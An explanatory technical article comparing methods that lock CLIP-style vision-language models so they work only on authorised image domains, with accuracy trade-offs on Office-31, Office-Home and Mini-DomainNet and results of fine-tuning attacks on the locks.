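# Trade-offs between authorised and unauthorised accuracy in locked vision-language models

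## What a locked vision-language model is and how it is measured

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text together, which lets it match a picture with a written description. A domain is a set of images that share a source or style. A locked vision-language model is one that its owner has trained further to keep its original accuracy in authorised domains (photographs, for example) and to classify images badly in all others (sketches, for example). These aims can conflict because the same network handles every domain, so training it to fail on sketches can also make it worse at photographs. Researchers who compare locks mostly measure how much accuracy falls in authorised domains and how much it falls in the others.

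### How CLIP classifies an image

Much of the recent work locks the same model, OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. Image and text vectors have the same length, so they can be compared directly. CLIP compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs and raised the similarity between each image and its own text while lowering the similarity between mismatched images and texts in the batch.

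Classification then needs no further training. Suppose the classes are dog, cat and car. The user puts each name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog.", and the text encoder turns the three sentences into three vectors. The image encoder turns the picture into a fourth. The predicted class is the one whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the picture. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) gives the same rule, which in slightly simplified notation is:

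$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i}\ \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_i)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_i)\|}$$

Here f(x) is the image vector for picture x, and g(t_i) is the text vector for the sentence that names class i. With this rule, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 classes, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

The text vectors do the work that a conventional classifier leaves to its final layer of weights. Changing the sentences therefore changes the classifier, even if nobody touches the image encoder, and the effect can be surprisingly large. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, found that putting "a" before the class name raised accuracy on one dataset by more than 5%. Their answer to this sensitivity was prompt tuning. It replaces the words around the class name with vectors that a computer learns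 from labelled images:

1. Start with a prompt of, say, 16 random vectors followed by the class name.
2. Run the prompts through the text encoder and the training images through the image encoder, and turn the similarities into class probabilities.
3. Measure the classification error and pass the correction back through the text encoder to the 16 vectors, leaving every weight in both encoders frozen.

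Each vector holds 512 numbers, so a 16-vector prompt shared by all classes has 8,192 trainable values, compared with 63 million in CLIP's base text encoder alone. With 16 labelled images per class, the learned prompts beat handwritten ones by about 15% on average over 11 datasets. They were also more robust than handwritten prompts when the test images came from a different domain. This robustness helps most users, but it is a problem for an owner who wants to confine a model to one domain, because CLIP tuned on photographs tends to be good at sketches as well.

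### Domain and class

An aeroplane can appear in clip art, a painting, a photograph or a pencil sketch. All four pictures belong to the same class, but each belongs to a different domain. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018), which introduced the large image collection DomainNet, describes gathering most of the pictures by typing a category and a domain into image search engines ("aeroplane painting"). An ordinary classifier should answer "aeroplane" for all four pictures, whereas a locked model with photographs authorised should answer "aeroplane" for the photograph and get the other three wrong. Because a lock doesn't change the list of classes, making a model unable to recognise aeroplanes in any style would be a different task.

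Classifiers lose accuracy when their images come from a new source, an old problem known as domain shift. *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (Saenko, Kulis and colleagues, 2010) was one of the first studies of it in object recognition. Nearly all later work aimed to reduce this loss, whereas a lock is designed to make it as large as possible.

### Why an owner would lock a model

One motive for locking a model is to sell its uses separately, since training a good one takes data, computing power and skilled labour. A firm might license a classifier to a shop for product photographs and charge another customer to use it on drawings. If the classifier is an unlocked CLIP model, no technical barrier stops the shop from using its copy on drawings too.

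Safety is the other motive. *Authorize-on-Demand* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of driving and medical image analysis, where predictions on data outside a model's intended use could be dangerous. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced this kind of lock, gives the hypothetical example of a company that trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants to keep teenagers from using it. The survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) extends the idea to language models, treating harmful data as the unauthorised domain.

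A lock restricts the data a model can be used on, whereas older protections help prove who owns the model or control who can run it. An ownership watermark is a hidden signature that lets an owner prove, after a leak, whose model it is. One common kind makes the marked model fail when the input image carries a secret pattern. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Model IP Protection via Prompt-based Learning*, tested a mark of this kind with IP-CLIP, their method of learning prompts for a frozen CLIP. On Amazon product images, the marked model scored 81.3% without the pattern and 3.8% with it, while an unmarked CLIP scored 81.3% and 80.0% respectively. That gap is good evidence of ownership, but the mark doesn't stop a thief from using the model on images without the pattern. Encrypting the weights with a secret key is stronger, since only a key-holder can run the model, but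 a key-holder can still run it on any data.

To build one, the owner adds a second term to the usual training objective. In the general form that Hong and colleagues give, training minimises

$$\text{error}_{\text{authorised}} - \lambda \cdot \text{error}_{\text{unauthorised}}$$

The minus sign rewards mistakes in the unauthorised domain, and λ sets how much they count. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training.

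An attacker can also weaken a lock after training. Hong and colleagues attacked five locks, on small image classifiers rather than CLIP, by fine-tuning each locked model with a tenth of the authorised training data. The most effective attack raised unauthorised accuracy from 9.9–24.8% to 44.3–63.7%. Unless a paper reports an attack, its accuracy figures are for a locked model that nobody has tampered with.

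### The two drops, residual accuracy and chance level

Every measurement starts from an unlocked baseline, CLIP with prompts tuned on the authorised domain, which the papers call SL-CLIP (SL for supervised learning). Two differences are calculated from this baseline, both in percentage points.

- **Authorised loss** is the baseline's accuracy in the authorised domain minus the locked model's accuracy there. The owner wants it near zero. It can be negative, if the locked model happens to do better.
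- **Unauthorised drop** is the same subtraction in an unauthorised domain, and the owner wants it large.

The papers write these as Drop_a and Drop_u (or D_a and D_u), and some also combine them into a single weighted score. Both depend on the baseline as well as the lock. A poorly tuned baseline would make any authorised loss look smaller, and the unauthorised drop cannot exceed the baseline's unauthorised accuracy.

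*Authorize-on-Demand* gives an example of that second limit. A baseline tuned on artistic images scored 68.0% on clip art and 89.8% on product images. The paper's own lock, AoD-IP, reduced these scores to 2.7% and 4.2%. The drop is larger for product images (85.6 points, against 65.3 for clip art), even though the locked model is slightly less accurate on clip art. Residual accuracy, the accuracy a locked model keeps in an unauthorised domain, avoids this confusion and is worth reading alongside the drop.

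The natural baseline for residual accuracy is chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is one divided by the number of classes. The formal definition of a lock in the CLIP papers requires predictions on unauthorised images to be statistically independent of the true labels, which in practice means accuracy close to chance. Some locks push accuracy below chance, potentially to 0%, by training the model towards wrong answers or, as AoD-IP does, by adding an extra answer that means "unauthorised".

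### Benchmarks and training settings

Most of the results on CLIP come from three image collections, which were built to study domain shift or to help models overcome it. All the domains within each collection have the same classes, which makes the collections suitable both for that purpose and for testing locks.

| Benchmark | Classes | Domains | Images | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 31 | Amazon, DSLR, Webcam | 4,652 | 3.2% |
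| Office-Home | 65 | Art, Clipart, Product, Real-World | about 15,500 | 1.5% |
| Mini-DomainNet | 126 | Clipart, Painting, Real, Sketch | 140,006 | 0.8% |

Office-31, from Saenko and colleagues, has three domains. Its web page, *Domain Adaptation for Object recognition*, describes them as images from the web (the Amazon domain), a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects, comes from *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017). Its classes are uneven in size, and the smallest class in its Art domain has only 15 images.

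Mini-DomainNet is a smaller version of DomainNet, a dataset of about 600,000 images in 345 classes and six domains. *Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning* (2020) explains that DomainNet was reduced because labels in some domains and classes were very noisy, and because experiments on a smaller set of 96 by 96 pixel images need less computation. Photographs dominate the smaller set, with 65,609 images in the Real domain and 18,703 in Clipart.

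Researchers train locks in three settings, which differ in what the training data contain and in what counts as authorised.

- In the **known-domain setting** ("target-specified" in the papers), training uses images from the unauthorised domain that the researchers later test.
- In the **unseen-domain setting** ("target-free" or "source-only"), training has only authorised images and altered copies of them, which stand in for whatever other domains the model may meet.
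- In the **watermark-key setting** ("applicability authorization"), the model should work only on authorised-domain images that carry a set watermark, and should fail on the same images without it.

The watermark in the last setting is a mark on the input picture that works like a password, unlike the ownership pattern described earlier, which makes a model fail.

### One row worked by hand

The IP-CLIP paper reports a known-domain test on Office-31 with Amazon as the authorised domain.

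| Test domain | Unlocked baseline | IP-CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (authorised) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 0.0 |
| DSLR | 87.5% | 7.5% | 80.0 |
| Webcam | 88.8% | 8.8% | 80.0 |

The authorised loss is 79.4 − 79.4 = 0 points. The unauthorised drops are 87.5 − 7.5 = 80.0 and 88.8 − 8.8 = 80.0, so their mean is 80.0 points. The remaining accuracies of 7.5% and 8.8% are above the chance level of 3.2%. A fall to chance would have been a mean drop of about 84.9 points, so IP-CLIP achieved roughly 94% of that drop.

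In the baseline column, CLIP tuned on Amazon images was more accurate on DSLR and Webcam images than on Amazon images. It had no existing weakness on those two domains, so the lock caused all of the failure there.

Each unauthorised domain in this setting is a separate task with its own training. Wang and colleagues locked one model against DSLR and another against Webcam, so the row combines results from two models and does not establish that either one fails on both domains.

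The Office-31 figures are also coarse. In the paper's known-domain results, every unauthorised accuracy is, after rounding, a multiple of 1.25 points, as it would be with a test set of 80 images per domain. If that is the size, each image changes the score by 1.25 points, and 7.5% means six correct answers, where guessing would give two or three. A reported loss of zero in authorised accuracy on Office-31 would then mean only that any real loss was too small for a test of this size to detect.

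## Separating domain features: NTL, CUTI-Domain and CUPI-Domain

The general training objective for a lock subtracts the unauthorised error from the authorised error, but it does not specify where in the network the failure should happen. An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a vector of features, and a final classifier, which turns that vector into a class. Training could make the final classifier misclassify sketches while the features of a sketched dog stay almost identical to those of a photographed dog. Anyone with a few labelled sketches could then retrain the final classifier and undo the lock. NTL, CUTI-Domain and CUPI-Domain therefore all use the features that distinguish one domain from another, but in different ways.

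### NTL

Non-transferable learning (NTL) comes from Wang and colleagues, whose 2021 paper raised this worry about retraining. Their network minimises

$$E_a - \min\left(\beta,\ \alpha \cdot E_u \cdot D\right), \qquad D = \min\left(\beta',\ \alpha' \cdot \text{MMD}\right)$$

- **E_a** is the classification error on authorised images, measured by how far the predicted probabilities are from the true labels.
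- **E_u** is the same error on unauthorised images.
- **D** measures how far apart the features of the two domains lie.
- **α and α′** are scaling factors, both 0.1, and **β and β′** are caps, both 1.

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of vectors. Let k be a similarity score for two vectors that equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

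$$k(z, z') = e^{-\|z - z'\|^2}$$

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\left[k(z_a, z_a')\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(z_a, z_u)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k(z_u, z_u')\right]$$

The first and last terms are the average similarity within each domain, and the middle term is the average similarity between them. Suppose features are single numbers and every image in both domains has the feature 0. Then the MMD is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. If all the unauthorised features move to 1, the MMD rises to about 1.26, and if they move to 3, it is just under its maximum of 2. Wang and colleagues used five versions of k with different widths and found that the choice of widths made little difference.

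The caps are there because a classification error has no upper limit and keeps growing as the probability the network gives the right class approaches zero. Without a cap, training could go on lowering the objective by making wrong answers on sketches more confident, while accuracy on photographs decayed. The cap stops the subtracted term at 1, after which training can lower the objective only by classifying authorised images better. The inner cap limits the reward for distance in the same way. Hong and colleagues note that methods which maximise an error can have trouble converging, even though several of them use a cap of this kind.

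NTL multiplies E_u by D, so increasing one has little effect on the objective while the other is small. Wrong answers on sketches count for almost nothing while the features of sketches and photographs overlap, which discourages the easy solution of spoiling only the final classifier. NTL separates the features because, in theory, a larger MMD goes with features that carry more information about which domain a picture came from. Wang and colleagues prove this for domains of equal size whose features are spread symmetrically around a centre. Researchers who want a model to work everywhere usually try to remove that information.

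The paper also contains an early measurement of the trade-off. Wang and colleagues varied α, the weight on the unauthorised term, from 0.01 to 0.5 and retrained the network each time. With STL10 authorised and CIFAR10 unauthorised (two sets of small photographs with ten classes), authorised accuracy fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. Unauthorised accuracy was 11.1% at the lowest weight and 12.1% at the highest, so the larger weight did not strengthen the lock. With two sets of digits, the same change reduced authorised accuracy by only one point. Unauthorised accuracy was already near the chance level of 10% at the smallest weight, so a larger weight could do little to reduce it further.

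### CUTI-Domain

*Model Barrier* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from a separate group, objects that the MMD takes no account of class. The formula above contains no labels, so it pushes the whole set of photographs away from the whole set of sketches, wherever the dogs and cats lie within each. The paper argues that this blurs the classes in the authorised domain and so lowers accuracy there. It also argues that NTL compares averages over a limited set of samples and ignores outliers, which leaves the region where the model still works too loosely bounded.

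Their alternative, the Compact Un-Transferable Isolation Domain (CUTI-Domain), adds an artificial domain between the authorised and unauthorised ones and trains the network to fail on it too. The method draws on style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. Researchers in that field treat the mean and variance of each feature channel as an image's style (its texture, brightness, colour saturation and so on) and whatever remains after normalising them as its content. The isolation domain combines unauthorised content with authorised style. If photographs are authorised and sketches are not, it consists of sketches whose feature channels have the means and variances of photographs.

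The mixing happens inside the network, so no one has to draw a new picture. At each block of the feature extractor:

1. Take the features of an authorised image and of an isolation-domain image, which starts out as an ordinary unauthorised image.
2. Compute the mean and variance of each channel of the authorised features, and pass both through a small trainable layer.
3. Multiply the isolation features by the transformed variance and add the transformed mean.
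4. Send the result on to the next block.

Training then minimises two losses, switching between them every epoch (a pass through the training data). The first is the authorised error minus the error on the isolation domain, and the second is the authorised error minus the error on the real unauthorised images. Neither loss includes an MMD term or a product.

Wang and colleagues describe the isolation domain as a barrier. A network that must fail on sketches with photographic statistics needs a boundary close to the real photographs, and ordinary sketches should then fall well outside it. The evidence that the barrier itself contributes much is weaker. When they trained with only the real unauthorised images, only the isolation domain, or both at once, unauthorised accuracy was close to that of the alternating version. The alternating version always had the lowest unauthorised accuracy, but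 its advantage was slight except on the simplest data.

### CUPI-Domain

A year later, the same group published an extension, the Compact Un-transferable Pyramid Isolation Domain (CUPI-Domain), in *Say No to Freeloader* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). CUPI-Domain made three main changes.

They first cleaned up the mixing step. CUTI-Domain lays authorised style over features that still carry their old style, whereas CUPI-Domain removes the old mean and variance before adding the new ones:

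$$f_i' = \frac{f_i - \mu(f_i)}{\sigma(f_i)} \cdot \text{Conv}(\sigma(f_a)) + \text{Conv}(\mu(f_a))$$

Here f_i is the isolation-domain feature, f_a the authorised feature, μ and σ the mean and variance, and Conv the small trainable layer.

CUPI-Domain also adds memory banks, which store the average style of each class at every block of the extractor. A single training batch of 32 images may contain few dogs or none, so a running record gives a steadier estimate of what dogs look like in the authorised domain. The "pyramid" in the name refers to the extractor's levels, from fine texture in the early blocks to larger patterns in the later ones.

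The stored averages feed two new terms in the objective. A style term rewards the network when the mean and variance of an unauthorised image differ from the stored authorised values for the same class, at every level. A discriminative term uses the features just before the final classifier to push authorised images away from the isolation domain's class averages and pull unauthorised images towards them. Unlike the MMD, both terms make comparisons within the same class, which addresses the group's own criticism of NTL. The three domains now go through the network together instead of in alternate epochs, and a cap like NTL's limits the subtracted errors.

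An ablation test of one lock used Office-Home's artistic images as the authorised domain and its product images as the unauthorised domain. An unlocked image network scored 64.9% on the product images. Subtracting the unauthorised error alone reduced this to 10.4%, adding the isolation domain reduced it to 9.9%, and adding the memory banks and both new terms reduced it to 8.1%. Subtraction therefore accounted for nearly all of the drop. The test measured only unauthorised accuracy, so it doesn't show which part, if any, protected accuracy on the authorised domain.

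### What the original papers reported

All three papers used networks trained on images alone. On datasets of digits, such as handwritten numerals and photographed house numbers, Wang and colleagues found that NTL cut unauthorised accuracy to around the 10% chance level for most pairs of authorised and unauthorised data, and lowered authorised accuracy by one to two points. On four of those datasets, NTL lowered authorised accuracy by a mean of 1.30 points and unauthorised accuracy by 46.48, compared with 0.13 and 55.94 for CUTI-Domain and 0.02 and 56.83 for CUPI-Domain.

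The accuracy drops reported for NTL and CUTI-Domain differ by 9.5 points, but more than half of that difference comes from the baselines. The CUTI-Domain paper took NTL's drops from the NTL paper, whose unlocked networks averaged 58.4% accuracy on unauthorised digits, against 64.0% for the CUTI-Domain paper's networks. Residual accuracy was 11.9% for NTL and 8.1% for CUTI-Domain, a difference of about four points.

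The methods differed more on a harder test, the full DomainNet with its 345 classes. Wang and colleagues measured mean authorised losses of 16.06 points for NTL, 5.82 for CUTI-Domain and 3.55 for CUPI-Domain. When quick line drawings were the authorised domain, NTL lost 48.12 of the 51.0 points that the unlocked network had scored, which left the model almost useless to authorised users. They attributed this to the MMD, which does not take class into account and so does more harm when there are more classes to keep apart. NTL had the largest unauthorised drop, 17.70 points against 14.71 for CUPI-Domain, but a network that fails on every domain also scores well on that measure.

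The chest X-ray test exposes a different weakness. The task had two classes, tuberculosis or not, and X-rays from two sources served as the domains. CUPI-Domain lost no authorised accuracy and removed on average 76% of the unauthorised accuracy, which leaves at most about 24%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A user who reversed every answer would be right about three-quarters of the time or more. Rewarding errors without limit is a poor way to lock a two-class model, because reliably wrong answers still reveal the correct class. A wrong answer reveals far less when there are 65 or 126 classes.

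### The re-runs on CLIP

These older figures come from different networks and, in some cases, different baselines. For their 2026 comparison with AoD-IP, Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three methods for CLIP from the original source code and measured each against the same unlocked baseline. The table gives their means in the known-domain setting. The residual accuracies are averages over the individual pairs listed in their supplement.

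| Benchmark | Method | Authorised loss (points) | Unauthorised drop (points) | Residual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | NTL | 2.07 | 65.00 | 23.6% |
| Office-31 | CUTI-Domain | 1.27 | 82.93 | 5.6% |
| Office-31 | CUPI-Domain | 0.90 | 83.48 | 5.1% |
| Office-Home | NTL | 0.57 | 39.79 | 42.9% |
| Office-Home | CUTI-Domain | 1.38 | 61.24 | 21.5% |
| Office-Home | CUPI-Domain | 0.75 | 63.08 | 19.6% |
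| Mini-DomainNet | NTL | 1.00 | 50.48 | 32.7% |
| Mini-DomainNet | CUTI-Domain | 2.20 | 63.29 | 19.9% |
| Mini-DomainNet | CUPI-Domain | 1.40 | 64.90 | 18.3% |

The three authorised losses for Mini-DomainNet appear to omit the Sketch row by mistake, since they match the average of the Clipart, Painting and Real rows. With all four rows, the means are 0.90 for NTL, 1.83 for CUTI-Domain and 1.15 for CUPI-Domain, and the order of the methods stays the same.

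All three methods mostly preserve accuracy on the authorised domain. Each was tested on 11 authorised domains across three benchmarks, and accuracy there fell by less than two points in 27 of the 33 results. The largest drop was 5.3 points, for CUTI-Domain with paintings authorised, compared with 3.1 points for CUPI-Domain in the same setting.

NTL's small losses of authorised accuracy come with weak locks. On Office-Home, CLIP locked with NTL still classified 42.9% of unauthorised images correctly, twice the figure for CUTI-Domain and nearly thirty times chance. This average combines pairs that NTL locked well with a few that it barely locked. NTL failed in almost the opposite way on DomainNet, where it lost a great deal of authorised accuracy. On CLIP it had the smallest authorised loss on two of the three benchmarks, so the complaint that the MMD damages authorised classes does not explain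 its results here.

A different possible explanation is that NTL's objective multiplies E_u by D, though the re-runs don't test this. Unlocked CLIP is already accurate on most unauthorised domains, so E_u starts small, and D also starts small if the two domains have similar features. Each factor scales the reward for increasing the other, so when both are small, the objective barely pushes the network towards a lock. CUTI-Domain and CUPI-Domain avoid this problem by subtracting the unauthorised error directly. NTL's scaling factors, which were chosen for older and smaller networks, may also suit CLIP badly.

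Choosing between NTL and CUPI-Domain involves a lopsided trade-off on two benchmarks. On Office-Home, CUPI-Domain lowers unauthorised accuracy by 23 points more than NTL, but authorised accuracy by only 0.18 points more. On Mini-DomainNet, the differences are 14 points for unauthorised accuracy and 0.40 for authorised. On Office-31, CUPI-Domain is better on both measures.

CUPI-Domain has a lower mean authorised loss and a higher mean unauthorised drop than CUTI-Domain on all three benchmarks. Its unauthorised drop was larger in all 11 domains, and its authorised loss was smaller in nine and equal in the other two. Some of these differences are tiny. If the Office-31 test sets do hold only 80 images each, CUPI-Domain's advantage there in authorised accuracy amounts to about one image across three domains. The same group designed both methods and ran the comparison. Still, 11 results in the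 same direction are hard to attribute to chance, and they indicate that a stronger lock need not mean a greater loss of authorised accuracy.

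## Two defences that lost much authorised accuracy: H-NTL and SOPHON

NTL, CUTI-Domain and CUPI-Domain lowered CLIP's authorised accuracy by about two points or less on average. In the same 2026 comparison, H-NTL lowered it by 19 points on Office-Home and SOPHON by nearly seven. H-NTL was designed to damage the authorised domain less than NTL does, and SOPHON was designed to survive further training. Neither method was developed with CLIP, and a group with competing methods ran the comparison, so the size of these losses should be interpreted with some care.

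### How H-NTL separates content from style

*Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness in NTL, which pushes the features of two domains apart without distinguishing what a picture shows from how it looks. In the paper's example, a wildlife park trains a model on its own photographs of camels and sheep and wants the model to fail on a zoo's. The park's camels stand in desert and its sheep on grass, so a network can do well in training by learning to associate sand with camels, and can fail on the zoo's pictures by learning to ignore the animals. That satisfies NTL's objective, but the model may then misclassify a camel on grass in the park.

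A small experiment with handwritten digits shows the effect. The authorised domain had red 0s and green 1s, and the unauthorised domain had uncoloured digits from another collection. NTL and H-NTL both scored 100% on the authorised test digits. When the researchers recoloured those digits white, NTL fell to 49.2%, no better than guessing, while H-NTL scored 97.2%.

H-NTL rests on a causal model, a set of assumptions about which variables produce which others. Leaving out random noise, it is

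$$X = f_x(C, S), \qquad Y = f_y(C), \qquad D = f_d(S)$$

Here X is the picture, Y its class and D its domain. C is the content, which alone determines the class, and S is the style, which covers everything else in the picture, including the background. Content and style may be correlated, as camels and deserts are. If these assumptions hold, a locked model should use content in authorised pictures and style in unauthorised ones, since style alone carries little information about the class.

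Nobody can observe C and S directly, so H-NTL first trains a helper network to estimate them. The helper is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into vectors and rebuilds the picture from them. It has these parts:

- A content encoder and a style encoder each turn the picture into a vector of 256 numbers.
- One classifier predicts the class from the content vector alone, and another predicts the domain from the style vector alone.
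- A decoder rebuilds the picture from both vectors together.

Training maximises

$$\log p(y \mid c) + \log p(d \mid s) + \log p(x \mid c, s) - \text{KL}_c - \text{KL}_s$$

The first three terms reward correct classes, correct domains and accurate reconstruction. The two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence terms, which measure how much two probability distributions differ, keep the distributions of the content and style vectors close to a standard normal distribution. Together, these terms should give dogs from both domains similar content vectors and all sketches similar style vectors.

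Hong and colleagues checked the separation of style from content on CIFAR10 and STL10. Style vectors identified the domain at least 99.9% of the time, but the classes predicted from them were spread fairly evenly over all ten. Content vectors gave the right class for 64% to 93% of pictures, depending on the class, but were little use for telling the domains apart.

The helper network is then frozen, and the locked model learns to copy its outputs by minimising

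$$\|F(x_a) - h(c_a)\|^2 + \lambda_t\,\|F(x_u) - h(s_u)\|^2$$

F gives the locked model's scores for each class, and h is the helper's content classifier. The locked model copies the scores that h produces from the content vector for an authorised photograph, and from the style vector for an unauthorised sketch. The scores from the style vector are almost useless for finding the class, because h learned only from content vectors. Training minimises both terms, which are errors, so H-NTL doesn't need the minus sign or the caps in NTL's objective.

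The weight λ_t balances the two domains. It was 1 in the main experiments and ranged from 0.0001 to 10 in other tests. When it was too small, unauthorised accuracy stayed high, and when it was too large, the model failed in the authorised domain as well.

H-NTL lost almost no authorised accuracy in the original known-domain tests, which used VGGs, an older family of image classifiers. Across 11 results on six pairs of domains, the largest loss was 1.2 points, and in seven of those results the locked model was more accurate than the unlocked one.

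An ablation test suggests that such gains come from copying the helper's content scores. With Office-Home's product images authorised and its clip art unauthorised, the unlocked network scored 75.6% on product images. A model that copied only the content scores, with no lock, scored 77.6%, and the full H-NTL scored 76.4%. Copying may therefore have added two points, and the lock may have removed about one. These gaps are only suggestive because repeated runs varied by one to two points.

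### How SOPHON simulates fine-tuning

H-NTL's training considers the model only as the owner releases it. Someone who has the weights and some labelled sketches can go on training until the model recognises sketches again. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, set out to prevent this. They were thinking of public models that someone might fine-tune to infer people's sexual orientation or to generate violent images. SOPHON has three goals:

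- **Intactness:** the model stays accurate in its original domain.
- **Non-transferability:** the released model performs badly in a restricted domain.
- **Non-fine-tunability:** it still performs badly there after fine-tuning on data from that domain.

They count a lock as successful if fine-tuning the protected model takes as many resources as training a new one from scratch. An attacker can always train from scratch, so such a lock removes any advantage of starting from the protected model.

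In the terms used for other locks, SOPHON minimises

$$\mu \cdot \text{error}_{\text{authorised}}(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[\text{error}_{\text{unauthorised}}(\phi(\theta))\right]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, φ(θ) for the weights after fine-tuning with some strategy φ, and μ sets how much authorised accuracy counts. If φ changes nothing, this is the ordinary objective for a lock. The difficulty is that no formula gives φ(θ), because fine-tuning is itself a long series of small changes. SOPHON therefore runs the fine-tuning during training:

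1. Copy the current model, either whole or with a fresh final layer.
2. Fine-tune the copy on a sample of unauthorised images, for up to 50 rounds in the original experiments.
3. After each round, measure the copy's error on other unauthorised images, and add up these errors.
4. Adjust the original model's weights to make that total error larger.
5. Train the original model on authorised images to restore its accuracy there, and repeat.

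SOPHON builds on model-agnostic meta-learning, which simulates fine-tuning to find weights that adapt to a new task in a few steps. SOPHON uses the same simulation to find weights from which fine-tuning makes little progress.

Maximising the usual classification error can make training unstable, so SOPHON also replaces that objective. One replacement trains the model to give every class the same probability on unauthorised images. Another reverses the labels, so the correct class counts as wrong and all others as right. With both, the weight updates shrink as the model gets worse at the restricted task, which helps training converge.

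### What both locks cost on CLIP

The known-domain re-runs by Wang and colleagues give the following means, with CUPI-Domain for comparison.

| Benchmark | Method | Authorised loss (points) | Unauthorised drop (points) | Residual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | H-NTL | 3.37 | 83.53 | 5.0% |
| Office-31 | SOPHON | 2.25 | 85.02 | 3.6% |
| Office-31 | CUPI-Domain | 0.90 | 83.48 | 5.1% |
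| Office-Home | H-NTL | 19.38 | 69.34 | 13.4% |
| Office-Home | SOPHON | 6.55 | 46.80 | 35.9% |
| Office-Home | CUPI-Domain | 0.75 | 63.08 | 19.6% |
| Mini-DomainNet | H-NTL | 16.70 | 74.38 | 8.8% |
| Mini-DomainNet | SOPHON | 8.84 | 48.48 | 34.7% |
| Mini-DomainNet | CUPI-Domain | 1.40 | 64.90 | 18.3% |

H-NTL's worst result on Office-Home was when clip art was the authorised domain, and accuracy on it fell from 75.0% to 46.2%. On Mini-DomainNet, accuracy on authorised sketches fell from 80.7% to 42.0%.

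The paper understates this problem. Its text gives H-NTL's largest authorised loss as 28.83 points, on clip art, and calls it unacceptable in practice, but its table shows a loss of 38.70 points on sketches. The Mini-DomainNet means for authorised loss also omit the Sketch row for every method except AoD-IP. Including that row raises H-NTL's mean from 16.70 to 22.20 points and slightly lowers SOPHON's, from 8.84 to 8.76.

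H-NTL produced stronger locks than CUPI-Domain on the two larger benchmarks, but it reduced authorised accuracy by much more than it further reduced unauthorised accuracy. On Office-Home, it removed 6 more points of unauthorised accuracy than CUPI-Domain and almost 19 more points of authorised accuracy. On Mini-DomainNet, with the Sketch row included, it removed 9 more points of unauthorised accuracy and 21 more of authorised accuracy.

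On those two benchmarks, SOPHON lost more authorised accuracy than CUPI-Domain and reduced unauthorised accuracy less. When Office-Home's artistic images were authorised, for instance, SOPHON reduced accuracy on them from 85.5% to 73.1%, yet the model still classified 64.0% of the unauthorised real-world photographs correctly. SOPHON had the larger unauthorised drop only on Office-31, by 1.5 points, and it lost 1.4 more points of authorised accuracy there.

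Wang and colleagues' individual results suggest that the two methods went wrong in different ways. On Mini-DomainNet, H-NTL lost more authorised accuracy when its lock was stronger. It lost 6.5 points and left 13.1% residual accuracy with photographs authorised, but lost 38.7 points and left 4.9% with sketches authorised. One would expect this pattern if the unauthorised term in its training objective had too much weight.

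SOPHON showed the reverse pattern on the same benchmark. Its authorised losses were largest when the unauthorised drops were smallest. With clip art authorised, it lost 6.2 points of authorised accuracy and unauthorised accuracy dropped by 52.5 points. With paintings authorised, the figures were 11.2 and 43.0. Losing more authorised accuracy did not produce a stronger lock, and these results look more like training that had not worked well for CLIP. Four authorised domains are too few to confirm the pattern for either method.

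### Whether locks survive further training

All of these CLIP figures describe models straight after locking, so they don't measure resistance to fine-tuning, which is SOPHON's purpose. Suppose two locks both leave 5% accuracy on sketches, and a little fine-tuning raises one to 70% and the other only to 15%. The second is much the better lock, but a test without fine-tuning scores them the same. SOPHON also meets a stricter condition, because the same weights must give wrong answers now and resist many possible rounds of training. The table includes any authorised accuracy SOPHON loses in gaining that resistance, but doesn't measure the resistance.

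Even so, SOPHON's locks on CLIP are weak. Non-transferability is one of SOPHON's goals, and a model that still classifies over a third of unauthorised images correctly before any fine-tuning has not met it.

In their 2025 survey, Hong and colleagues tested locks after further training, using their benchmark, NTLBench. They locked VGG-13 networks on CIFAR10 and STL10, where chance accuracy is 10%, then trained them further with a tenth of the usual training data. An unlocked network scored 65.7% in the unauthorised domain. The table gives the highest unauthorised accuracy that each locked network reached with each kind of data.

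| Lock | Before further training | Authorised images, ordinary fine-tuning | Unauthorised images with labels | Unauthorised images without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 10.0% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-Domain | 10.7% | 10.9% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| CUPI-Domain | 11.3% | 11.4% | 58.4% | 43.6% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 16.2% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 38.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on authorised images barely affected three of the locks, but a specialised attack using the same kind of data broke all five. Unlabelled images from the unauthorised domain, which are much easier to collect than labelled ones, were enough to raise unauthorised accuracy above 40% for every lock.

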